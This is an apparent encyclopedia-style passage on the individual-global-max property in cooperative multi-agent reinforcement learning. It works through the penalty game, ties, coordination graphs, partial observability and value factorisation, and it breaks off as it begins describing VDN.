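# The individual-global-max property in cooperative multi-agent learning

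## What problem do agents face when each must choose its own action?

The individual-global-max (IGM) property is a condition on the scores that a team of learning agents uses to choose its actions. It holds when the actions that score highest for each agent individually also form the combination that scores highest for the team. The property is used in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Researchers often model robot swarms and autonomous driving as problems of this kind. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named the property in *QTRAN*, though earlier methods already relied on the idea.

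### A team with one reward

A common test task puts a few predators and a prey on a grid. In the version that Son and colleagues used, the team gains 1 when two or more predators catch the prey at the same time, and receives a penalty P when one predator catches it alone. They tried penalties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with two and with four predators. Each predator sees only its own surroundings. Whether it should close in on the prey depends on whether a teammate will do so at the same moment, which it may not be able to see. The difficulty is coordination rather than conflict, since all the predators share the same reward and none gains by working against the others.

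The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024). The world is in some state s, which the agents do not see directly. The agents act simultaneously, and their individual actions a_i form the joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_n). The team then receives a single reward R(s, a), the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a, and each agent gets its own observation. The agents aim to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

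One observation rarely reveals the whole state, so agents do better if they remember. Agent i's local history h_i is the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and the local histories of all the agents form the joint history h. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which in a Dec-POMDP may use only the agent's local history. Policies that use only the latest observation are easier to find, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse.

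The number of possible policies grows very quickly. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and they act for five steps, Amato's formula gives each agent 2^31 deterministic policies, about two billion, and the pair 2^62. Much of the difficulty arises because each agent sees only part of the state. If every agent could see the full state, one could solve the problem centrally, give every agent the same solution, and let each carry out its own part.

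### Learning the value of a joint action

Most of the methods that use the IGM property build on Q-learning. In the team version, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(h, a), the joint value, of the discounted future reward that the team can expect if it takes joint action a at joint history h and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it compares this estimate with a learning target, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that target:

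Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here h′ is the joint history after the step, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose two predators have stepped closer to the prey and earned no reward yet, and the best next joint action, in which both close in, has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the old estimate was 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.54. Over many such updates, the value of a catch spreads back to the moves that led to it. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

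The greedy action is the one with the highest score. An agent that always took it might never discover that one of its other scores was wrong, so agents explore during training. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent picks a random action with probability epsilon and the greedy action otherwise. Epsilon usually starts high and decreases. For instance, in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) lowered it from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 23,000 of 40,000 training episodes.

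The maximum in the learning target is easy to compute for one agent with four moves. But ten predators with four moves each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, joint actions, and a plain search compares all of them at every update. If the search instead stops at a poor joint action, the target is too low, and later updates carry the error back to earlier steps.

The predators still need to find the same maximum after training, but the problem is harder then. Finding the best joint action at h requires knowing h, and no single predator knows it.

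### Letting each agent learn alone

The obvious approach is to ignore joint actions. In independent Q-learning, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own local history and actions, using the shared reward and treating its teammates as part of the environment. Each agent then maximizes only over its own actions, and execution needs no communication.

The score an agent learns this way for each action is an average over whatever its teammates were doing when it tried that action. This would be fine if the teammates had fixed policies, since the agent would then face an ordinary single-agent problem, but they are learning too. A predator may find that approaching from the left works because a teammate tends to arrive from the right, and then the teammate changes its habits and what the predator learned no longer holds. Researchers call such an environment nonstationary because its rules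 change while the agent is learning them. The usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the rules do not change.

In Tan's 1993 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, two hunters could capture a prey only if both were in or next to its cell. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. The hunters succeeded when they happened to choose the same one and failed otherwise, and their performance kept fluctuating however long they trained. Hunters that could also see where their partner was started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but ended up well ahead. Tan attributed the independent hunters' trouble to their inability to tell a nearby partner from a distant one, so the experiment is evidence about missing information at least as much as about shifting environments.

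In theory, independent learning can be stable in the simplest games. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that repeatedly play a single-step game. They argued that independent learners will almost surely converge if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying all its actions, and exploration fades over time. The learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone, but this may not be the best joint action. For tasks with many steps and partial observation, Amato's textbook describes it as an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and to what, though it notes that the method can perform well in practice.

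### Training together, acting apart

Agents that must act separately can often learn together. For example, a team of robots may train in a simulator, where the training algorithm can record everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the observations and actions of all agents during training, and even the true state if the simulator provides it. After training, each agent acts on its local history alone. Amato calls this by far the most popular form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, traces the general idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s, and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

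Within this scheme, the methods that matter for the IGM property give each agent a utility Q_i(h_i, a_i), a score for each of its own actions given its local history. During training, another function combines the utilities into a joint value, and the algorithm updates the utilities by training this joint value towards the learning target. After training, the team no longer needs the combining function, and each agent uses its own utility to choose its greedy action.

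A utility only ranks an agent's actions. It looks like an independent learner's score, but Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* against reading it as a forecast of reward. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three actions lead to the same greedy action as scores of 300, 20 and −5, and neither set has to match any reward the team could earn.

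### The penalty game

A small game isolates the coordination problem. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the payoff shown in the table, which uses numbers from Son and colleagues. The game has no state and ends after one step, so the true joint value of each joint action is its payoff.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
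| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

It resembles the predators' problem. Action A represents trying to catch the prey, which brings a reward if both agents try and a penalty if only one does. B and C are cautious alternatives. The best joint action is (A, A).

The value of A to agent 1 depends on what agent 2 plays. If agent 2 plays A, then A is agent 1's best reply, with a payoff of 8 against −12 for B or C. If agent 2 plays B or C, then A is the worst reply, with −12 against 0. If agent 2 plays A with probability p, then A gives agent 1 an average payoff of 8p − 12(1 − p), or 20p − 12, while B and C each give −12p. A is therefore the better choice only if p is greater than 3/8. A teammate that picks at random plays A with probability 1/3, which is slightly too low, so agents that start by exploring at random tend to learn to avoid A. This problem is known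 as relative overgeneralisation.

Once they have learned that, they have little reason to change. When both agents play B, switching alone to C still gives 0, and switching alone to A gives -12. All four combinations of B and C are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by switching alone, and so is (A, A). Exploration does not help much either. An epsilon-greedy teammate whose greedy action is B plays A with probability epsilon/3, which is at most 1/3 and so never reaches the 3/8 needed to make A the better choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents a similar game with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, in which greedy independent learners end up with the one worth 4.

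Knowing the whole table does not by itself remove the difficulty. The name "penalty game" goes back to Claus and Boutilier, whose version had two joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty for certain mismatches. They tested independent learners and agents that learned the value of every joint action. The second kind chose their own actions by expected payoff, given how often the other agent had played each of its actions, and performed much like the independent learners. With a penalty of −100, early random play made the risky actions look so bad that both kinds of learner were almost certain to finish at the safe joint action. The agents that learned joint values had the values of the better joint actions in their tables, but the way they turned those values into individual choices led them to the safe one.

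More recently, Atif and colleagues compared independent and centralised Q-learning on an 8-by-8 grid where predators and prey both learn, and centralised learning often did worse. With predators and prey equally fast, the shortest chases came when both sides learned independently. This is a reason not to assume that central training always helps, although the prey are opponents here, so the setting is not purely cooperative. It also matters that each centralised learner averaged the joint value over what the others might do and took the action with the best average, rather than looking for the best joint action. In the penalty game, an equally weighted average ranks A last, even though every number in the table is correct.

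Yet utilities that work are easy to write down. If each agent assigns a utility of 1 to A and 0 to B and C, both pick A without consulting each other, and the team earns 8. This works because A has the highest utility for both agents, even though the utilities don't predict the payoff.

In a game with nine cells, a person can find such utilities by eye. A training algorithm has to find them at every joint history, while the joint value is still changing, and for teams with far too many joint actions to check one by one. It would help to know in advance that the agents' separate greedy choices will always form the joint action with the highest team value, and this requires knowing the conditions under which they do.

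## What does the property say, and how does it make the search linear?

The definition in Son and colleagues starts from a joint value Q and a joint history h. The utilities Q_1, ..., Q_N of N agents satisfy IGM for Q at h if

argmax_a Q(h, a) = ( argmax_a1 Q_1(h_1, a_1), ..., argmax_aN Q_N(h_N, a_N) )

where argmax stands for the action with the highest score. The left side is a search over joint actions. On the right, each agent searches its own actions and the results are put side by side. The utilities given earlier for the penalty game, 1 for A and 0 for B and C, satisfy this: both sides equal (A, A).

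Son and colleagues call a task factorisable if its joint value has individual utilities that satisfy the property at every joint history. This condition is harder to meet when agents see only part of the state, because each agent must use the same utility at all joint histories it cannot tell apart.

The formula is ambiguous when two actions share the top score, since argmax could then mean either of them. Baisero and colleagues remove the ambiguity by letting argmax stand for the set of all top-scoring actions:

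argmax_a1 Q_1(h_1, a_1) × ... × argmax_aN Q_N(h_N, a_N) = argmax_a Q(h, a)

The sign × is the Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of one action from each agent's set. For the two sides to be equal, every combination of greedy actions must be a best joint action, and every best joint action must be such a combination. Suppose that both agents in the penalty game gave all three actions a utility of 0. Every action would be greedy, so the product would contain all nine joint actions. Only (A, A) is best, so the equality would fail and the agents' utilities would not satisfy the property.

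### What the definition leaves open

Both versions compare the utilities with a learned joint value, which may be wrong. If training on the penalty game goes badly, the learned joint value might be −5 for (A, A), 1 for (B, B) and 0 for everything else. Utilities that rank B highest would then satisfy IGM, and the agents would play (B, B) and earn 0 when they could have earned 8. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) accordingly describes the agents' joint choice as optimal "with respect to the learned" joint value.

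A utility only ranks an agent's actions, so any strictly increasing transformation of it, such as cubing every score, also preserves IGM as long as the joint value is unchanged.

IGM depends only on the top action in each agent's ranking, so satisfying it for the full game guarantees nothing about the game with one action removed. Suppose a fault stops agent 1 from playing A in the penalty game. Agent 1 then plays whichever of B and C has the higher utility, while agent 2 still plays A. The pair gets −12, although they would have got 0 if both had played B or C.

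### Ties

The set version of the property can hold even when several joint actions tie for best. Changing the payoff of (A, A) in the penalty game from 8 to −1 makes the four combinations of B and C, each worth 0, the best joint actions. These four are exactly the product of {B, C} with {B, C}, so the set version holds if each agent's utility is 0 for A and 1 for B and C.

Other ties cannot be expressed this way. Kok, Spaan and Vlassis (2002), in *An approach to noncommunicative multiagent coordination in continuous domains*, describe two agents who each choose a thriller (A) or a comedy (B) without knowing the other's choice. They earn 1 if they choose the same film and 0 otherwise, so the best joint actions are (A, A) and (B, B). If either agent has only one greedy action, the product of their greedy action sets leaves out at least one of these two. If both agents have two greedy actions,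 the product contains all four joint actions, including the two worth 0. No utilities produce the set {(A, A), (B, B)}, so the set version of IGM cannot hold for this table.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same result for the mirror-image game, which pays 1 when the agents choose differently. They also fitted three methods to its four payoffs: VDN, which adds the utilities; QMIX, which combines them with a monotone function; and QPLEX, which can represent any function with the property. None reached zero error when averaged over six random starts. They conclude that algorithms of this family fundamentally fail to converge on the game.

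That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which only rules out representing the payoffs exactly. If a model of the film game values (B, B) at 0.99 instead of 1 and gets every other payoff right, its only best joint action is (A, A). The set of best joint actions is then a product of two single-action sets, and utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy the set version of the property. The model is off by 0.01 in one cell, and the agents still earn the full reward of 1 every time. The same holds for any reduction, however small, so a model that covers every function with the property can come arbitrarily close to the true payoffs. An additive function cannot, because it forces the two matching cells to have the same total as the two mismatched ones.

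Another remedy is to agree on a rule for breaking ties. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, specifies "with consistent tie-breaking" when it explains how IGM recovers the best joint action. Consistency has to involve more than using the same rule. If both agents break ties alphabetically, they do well in the film game, but in the game of Fu and colleagues they both choose A and earn nothing. Kok and colleagues describe a convention that works in both games. It orders the agents and each agent's actions, and every agent knows these orderings. Agent 1 takes the first of its actions that belongs to a best joint action, and agent 2 takes its first best action given that choice. Agent 2 can work out agent 1's choice without communicating, but it must know the joint payoffs as well as its own utility.

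Exact ties are easy to overlook because they are rare in randomly generated problems. Son and colleagues tested their method on 310 games with nine random payoffs each, and wrote that matrix games always satisfy IGM. When payoffs are drawn at random between 0 and 1, there is almost always a single best joint action. Suitable utilities then exist, because each agent can be assigned 1 for its part of that joint action and 0 for everything else. The film game is a counterexample to the claim that all matrix games satisfy IGM. *Beyond Monotonicity* avoids the issue by assuming a unique best joint action. Neural network outputs also seldom tie exactly, so in practice a tie in the rewards tends to become a near-tie in the joint value, where small errors determine which joint action has the highest value.

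### Counting the cost

With N agents and K actions each, there are K^N joint actions but only N × K individual scores. If the property holds, N separate searches through K scores each find the best joint action at a given joint history.

| Team | Joint actions | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 3 actions (penalty game) | 9 | 6 |
| 10 agents, 4 actions | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 8 agents, 6 actions | 1,679,616 | 48 |
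| 10 agents, 10 actions | 10,000,000,000 | 100 |

The last row is the size of a resource-sharing task that Son and colleagues used, in which ten agents each set their usage to one of ten levels. An eleventh agent would multiply the number of joint actions by ten but add only ten individual scores, so the search over individual scores grows linearly with the number of agents. At a billion evaluations per second, checking all 10^10 joint actions takes ten seconds, and doing so a million times during training would take nearly four months.

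The property saves computation in two places, which *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) lists as the property's two advantages. One is in acting, where each agent only has to compare its own K scores.

The other is the learning target, which contains the value of the best next joint action. In the algorithm of Son and colleagues, each agent's utility supplies its greedy action at the next step, and the joint value is then evaluated once, at the combination ā′ of those actions:

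target = r + γ Q(h′, ā′)

If the property holds, Q(h′, ā′) is the maximum over all joint actions, found without a search over them. If it fails, the target is too low. Suppose a first move with no reward leads to the penalty game, γ is 0.9, and the joint value of the game is accurate. The correct target for the first move is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If agent 1's utility ranks A first but agent 2's wrongly ranks B first, ā′ is (A, B) and the target is 0.9 × −12 = −10.8. The algorithm then learns to avoid the move that leads to the reward.

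A poor maximiser also affects how agents act. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) points out that when agents choose their joint action by an imperfect search, they collect bad samples as well as computing wrong targets.

### Where the difficulty goes

A search through ten billion entries can shrink to a hundred comparisons only if the table has some known structure. Without it, any entry the search skipped could be the largest, so a method that is certain to find the maximum has to read them all. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, make this point about ordinary deep Q-learning, where the joint value is a single unstructured function of the joint action.

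The search is short under IGM because the utilities already encode the best joint action, just as the largest item in a sorted list is quick to find because the list has already been sorted. For example, suppose ten agents have ten actions each, and one joint action has a reward of 1 while all the others have a reward of 0. Anyone who knows the best joint action can easily write down utilities that satisfy IGM, but doing so amounts to specifying that action, and the definition doesn't help to find it.

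Methods that build the property into the joint value therefore have to find good joint actions during training, without a complete table of joint values. They allow only joint value functions that are maximized when each agent maximizes its own utility, and they adjust the joint value and the utilities together, using the joint actions that the agents try. In the example with one winning entry, a million joint actions chosen at random would include the winner with a probability of about one in ten thousand. If they don't include it, the algorithm sees only zeros, and the agents can satisfy the property throughout training and still miss the reward. Most real tasks are easier, because good joint actions often resemble each other and partial success often earns some reward. How good the utilities are then depends on the task, the exploration and the functions that the method allows.

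### Coordination graphs

An older approach keeps some of the interactions between agents in the joint value and accepts a search that takes more computation. Guestrin, Koller and Parr introduced it in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001) for problems whose rules are known in advance. A year later, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr applied it to learning in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that an agent's contribution often depends on only a few other agents. In their warehouse example, the value of a section manager's stock decisions depends on the sales manager's prices but not directly on what customer support does.

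A coordination graph has a node for each agent and a link between any two agents that must coordinate directly. The joint value is a sum of payoffs, each of which depends on the actions of linked agents. The worked example in both papers has four agents in a square:

Q = Q_1(a_1, a_2) + Q_2(a_2, a_4) + Q_3(a_1, a_3) + Q_4(a_3, a_4)

Here Q_1 to Q_4 are payoffs for pairs of agents rather than individual utilities. To maximise the sum, the procedure removes one agent at a time. Agent 4 appears only in Q_2 and Q_4, so its best action depends only on what agents 2 and 3 do. For every pair (a_2, a_3), it works out its best reply and records the resulting value:

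e_4(a_2, a_3) = max over a_4 of [ Q_2(a_2, a_4) + Q_4(a_3, a_4) ]

The problem now has three agents, with e_4 in place of the two payoffs that involved agent 4. Eliminating agent 3 in the same way leaves a function e_3(a_1, a_2), and eliminating agent 2 leaves e_2(a_1). Agent 1 picks the action with the highest e_2. The other agents then choose in reverse order of elimination. Agent 2 takes its best reply to agent 1, agent 3 replies to both, and agent 4 replies to agents 2 and 3. With ten actions each, this takes 2,110 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for a full search and 40 for separate utilities.

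The computation required grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which is the largest number of remaining agents that any agent must take into account when it is removed, given a good order of removal.

| Links between the agents | Largest number of others to consider | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| A chain | 1 | 910 |
| A ring | 2 | 8,110 |
| Every pair | 9 | more than 10^10 |

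If no agents are linked, the joint value is a sum of individual utilities, and the procedure reduces to the separate searches that IGM allows. If every pair is linked, the procedure must find the first removed agent's best action for every combination of the other nine agents' actions, so it no longer saves computation.

The links let the joint value represent interactions between agents. One link is enough to store the whole penalty game without error. It also works for the unmodified film game, despite the tie, because agent 1 picks either film and agent 2 then picks the same one. The agents' best actions do not need to form a product, since agent 2 knows agent 1's choice before making its own. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, the agents use this procedure both to act and to compute the maximum in the learning target, the same two places where IGM saves work.

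For densely linked teams, the usual substitute is message passing. Each agent repeatedly sends each neighbour an estimate, for every action the neighbour might take, of how much value its own side of the graph could then achieve. Böhmer and colleagues combined this with neural networks. Their method can link every pair of agents, and the computation per round still grows only polynomially with the number of agents and actions. With every pair linked, ten agents with ten actions each require about 9,000 basic operations a round, ignoring constant factors. In their predator-prey tasks, where catching prey alone carried a penalty, only their method solved the harder versions among those compared.

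However, the messages are guaranteed to settle on the right answer only if the graph has no cycles. When Yang and colleagues tested the procedure on random payoffs with every pair of agents linked, it picked the best joint action less often as the team grew. They also proved that even getting within a certain factor of the best value on such graphs is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their own method uses only graphs without cycles, where finding an exact answer takes little computation. Such a graph has at most N − 1 links, so they let the agents switch graphs as the situation changes.

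*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that some joint values cannot be written as a sum of payoffs for pairs of agents. A simple example is a reward that three predators earn only if all three close in together. Payoffs for groups of three or more would represent it, but they make the maximisation even harder.

The larger difference from IGM is that agents in a coordination graph must exchange messages at every step, or share enough information for each to work out the others' choices. Kok and colleagues used the second method with simulated football players, each of which computes its neighbours' actions as well as its own. This works as long as the players involved know each other's payoffs and see the relevant part of the field in the same way. Predators that each see only their own surroundings and cannot signal can't use either method, but they can still act using separate utilities,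 if utilities with the IGM property exist.

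## Can every joint value function be split this way?

Whether such utilities exist depends mainly on what each agent can see. *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) points out that the utilities serve two purposes. They let each agent choose an action without knowing what the others are choosing, and they replace information about the whole situation with local information. The first is always possible when there is a single best joint action, but the second sometimes isn't.

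### When every agent sees the joint history

Suppose every agent sees the whole joint history h, and one joint action a*(h) is better than all the others. Then the scores of 1 and 0 that worked for the penalty game work in general:

Q_i(h, a_i) = 1 if a_i is agent i's part of a*(h), and 0 otherwise.

Each agent has exactly one greedy action, and together these actions form a*(h), so IGM holds however large the penalties for other joint actions are. If a method fails on the penalty game, it therefore fails because of the functions it allows or how it learns.

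Suitable utilities can exist even when the agents don't see everything. If each joint history has a unique best joint action, they exist exactly when each agent's part of that joint action is the same at all joint histories the agent cannot tell apart. The construction above then works with h_i in place of h. For example, a predator that cannot see its teammate can still have a suitable utility if closing in is its best move wherever the teammate is. But if its best move depends on something it cannot see, its utility would have to rank different actions first for the same local history, which is impossible.

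### A coin that one agent sees

Suppose a fair coin lands where only agent 2 can see it. Both agents then choose heads or tails at the same time, and the team earns 1 if both choices match the coin.

| Joint action | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| (heads, heads) | 1 | 0 |
| (tails, tails) | 0 | 1 |
| Agents choose differently | 0 | 0 |

There are two joint histories, one for each side of the coin, but agent 1 has the same local history in both. IGM requires agent 1's only greedy action to be heads at the first joint history and tails at the second, which is impossible because its utility depends only on its local history. Giving the two actions equal utility doesn't help, because some combinations of the agents' greedy actions would then earn 0.

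A central controller that sees the coin earns 1 every time, but separate agents earn at most 1/2 on average. If agent 1 always chooses heads, the team can win only when the coin shows heads. If agent 1 instead chooses heads with probability q, the team still earns at most ½q + ½(1 − q) = 1/2 on average. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove more generally that a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so separate agents never need to randomise.

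In the film game, lowering one payoff by 0.01 was enough to make suitable utilities possible, but here the change has to be large. Suppose heads is agent 1's only greedy action. Then, when the coin shows tails, the model must assign a higher value to some joint action in which agent 1 chooses heads than to (tails, tails), even though the true values are 0 and 1 respectively. The errors in these two values add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is greater than 1/2.

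The result depends on who sees the coin:

| Who sees the coin | Central controller with the agents' observations | Best separate agents | Do suitable utilities exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Agent 2 only | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Neither agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | Only after breaking a tie |

In the last row, the controller has no more information than the agents. Both matching pairs are worth 1/2 on average, so they tie as in the film game, and a tiny change to one value breaks the tie. The serious failure occurs when one agent has information that another agent needs.

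Hong and colleagues prove a related result for joint values that depend on the true state. If the state changes but the agents' observations do not, their greedy actions stay the same, even if the best joint action changes. They also claim that it is "impossible in practical applications" for different states to share a best joint action. This is too strong, since a predator may well have to do the same thing in many states. Their standard is also stricter than IGM over joint histories. Under it, the last row of the table is a failure, although no controller limited to the agents' observations could do better.

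Hong and colleagues also looked for this loss in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. They trained a team whose units had a sight range of 9, then trained agents with a sight range of 0 to imitate that team. The imitators knew only their own unit's attributes and available actions, so they made wrong choices when situations that called for different actions looked the same to them. Hong and colleagues also argue that such errors accumulate when they feed back into the learning targets.

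### Values that separate agents cannot earn

The Q-learning update takes the maximum at each joint history separately. For the coin game this gives an average of

½ max_a Q(heads, a) + ½ max_a Q(tails, a) = 1.

Separate agents have to maximise in a different order. They first fix a rule for each agent, which assigns an action to each of its local histories, and then earn the average over joint histories:

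max over rules of [ ½ Q(heads, a) + ½ Q(tails, a′) ] = ½,

where a and a′ must contain the same action for agent 1. Oliehoek and colleagues describe each step of a Dec-POMDP in this way, as a Bayesian game, meaning a game in which players hold private information. The best rules take into account how likely each joint history is. If the coin landed on heads 70% of the time, agent 1 should always choose heads, and the team would earn 0.7.

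They also prove that values computed with too much shared information are never too low:

Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP

Q* is the value for separate agents who act as well as they can. Q_MDP assumes a single controller that sees the true state, and Q_POMDP a single controller that receives every agent's observations. Q_BG assumes that the agents share everything except their latest observations. For a move made just before the coin toss, Q_POMDP gives a later reward of 1, while Q_BG and Q* give the correct value of 1/2. If the agents must wait one step between the toss and their choices, Q_BG also gives 1, because it assumes that agent 2 shares what it saw before they choose.

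Without any restriction on the joint value, the Q-learning update moves it toward Q_POMDP, which can make a team prefer the wrong action. For example, suppose the coin game has a third action, "safe", that gives a reward of 0.9 if both agents choose it and 0 if only one does. Separate agents should always choose "safe", because they can get only 1/2 by trying to match the coin. But a central controller can get 1 by matching the coin, so accurate values for the controller rank "safe" second, whichever side the coin shows.

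A model that must satisfy IGM cannot represent those values, and here this helps the agents. The fit with the smallest total squared error, weighting all joint actions and both sides of the coin equally, moves the values of (safe, safe) and the matching pair to about 0.95 each. The value of (safe, safe) is slightly higher, so the agents choose it and earn 0.9.

The closest fit can also lead to a worse policy. If the reward for (safe, safe) is only 0.4, the agents do better by trying to match the coin. To make safe greedy, the model has to move two values by 0.3 for each side of the coin, which gives a total squared error of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. To make heads agent 1's greedy action, it has to move two values by 0.5 for tails only, which gives a total squared error of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. The closest fit therefore makes safe greedy, and the team earns 0.4 instead of 0.5.

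Training towards Q* would avoid the overestimate, but Q* is harder to define. Suppose that after seeing the coin, agent 2 steps left or right in view of agent 1, and then both choose. The value of stepping left on heads depends on what agent 2 would have done on tails. If agent 2 would have stepped right then, agent 1 can infer that the coin shows heads, and the team earns 1. If agent 2 always steps left, agent 1 learns nothing and may choose tails, which earns 0. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, except at the last step, the optimal value of a joint action at a joint history is undefined unless the agents' past policy is specified. Their method for computing Q* considers every possible past policy, which is feasible only for very small problems.

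Some papers assume that the joint value function can be split. *HyPOLE* (2026), which trains agents to meet formal specifications under partial observation, assumes that the joint value satisfies IGM at every joint history and concludes that the agents' greedy policies are optimal. If the joint value is the central controller's, this amounts to assuming that the agents lose nothing by acting separately, which excludes the coin game. Son and colleagues promise less, since they aim to split only factorisable tasks.

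### One ranking for several states

Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *PAC*, give an example in which the same problem distorts what a model learns. Their game has two states, each occurring half the time, and agent 1 sees the same thing in both. The payoffs are:

| | State 1, agent 2: A | State 1, agent 2: B or C | State 2, agent 2: A | State 2, agent 2: B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
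| **Agent 1: B** | −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A) in state 1 and (B, A) in state 2, so no utility for agent 1 can satisfy IGM in both. With a monotone function such as QMIX, agent 1's ranking of its actions also restricts the values of other joint actions. If its utility for A is at least as high as for B, switching from B to A cannot lower the joint value in either state, whatever agent 2 does. In state 2, the modelled value of (A, A), whose payoff is −2, must then be at least as high as that of (B, A), whose payoff is 4.

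When Zhou and colleagues trained QMIX on the game, it ranked B first for agent 1 and A first for agent 2 in both states. It estimated the value of (B, A) as 1.1 in state 1, where the true payoff is −2, and as 1.4 in state 2, where the true payoff is 4. Agents that follow these rankings choose (B, A) in both states and earn 1 on average. Weighted QMIX, a variant that puts more weight on good joint actions during training, learned the correct value of 4 for (A, A) in state 1, but estimated the value of (B, A) in state 2 as −1.6 instead of 4.

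Both models misrepresent the payoffs, and Zhou and colleagues treat both results as failures. But the agents trained with Weighted QMIX still earn as much as separate agents can. They play (A, A) in state 1 and combine A with B or C in state 2, which earns 2 on average. A central controller averages 4, but separate agents cannot average more than 2, because agent 1 has to use the same action in both states, and either A or B gives at most 4 in one state and 0 in the other.

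PAC, the paper's proposed method, gives the utilities an extra input during training, an encoded prediction of the best joint action. Agent 1's utility can then differ between the two states, and the learned joint value identifies the best joint action in each. After training, separate policy networks choose the actions without this input. More accurate joint values may help to train these networks, but their average reward in this game still cannot exceed 2.

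Giving the true state to the mixing function does not remove the limit either. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the state does not inform the agents' choice of action in QMIX and QPLEX. A message from agent 2 identifying the state would remove the limit, but NDQ, which learns messages between agents, also failed on the game when Zhou and colleagues tested it. They attribute the failure to messages that were not designed to improve the split.

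### Why planning for separate agents stays hard

Even with a complete description of the task, finding the best policies for separate agents can take an enormous amount of computation. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied whether a team can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. For two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. This holds even if the agents' observations together reveal the state, as they do in the coin game. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

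The corresponding problem for a single controller is solvable in polynomial time if the controller sees the state, and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the further rise to NEXP with separate agents to their lack of a common belief state. A single controller can plan from a belief state, which summarises its history as a probability for each possible state, but separate agents have different histories and so have no shared summary to use.

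The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a square board so that all neighbouring tiles fit together. A short description can specify a huge board, because doubling the width adds only one binary digit to the description. In the task, each agent learns the location of one square and names a tile for it. The team loses reward if both agents have the same square and name different tiles, or if they have neighbouring squares and their tiles do not fit. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board.

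A central controller that knows both squares has a much easier problem, because it only needs tiles that work for those two squares. If utilities satisfied IGM for the controller's joint value at every joint history, separate agents could do as well as the controller, and deciding how much reward they can get would be no harder than the single-controller problem. So unless PSPACE and NEXP are equal, no such utilities exist for some of the hard cases.

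## Why do additive and monotone functions satisfy the property, and what do they leave out?

Even when suitable utilities exist, a training algorithm has to find them. It can keep the utilities and the joint value consistent by computing the joint value from the utilities with a function that satisfies IGM for any utilities. VDN uses a sum, and QMIX uses a monotone function. It is easy to prove that both satisfy IGM, but many joint values, including that of the penalty game, have neither form.

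### Sums

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN. Its joint value is

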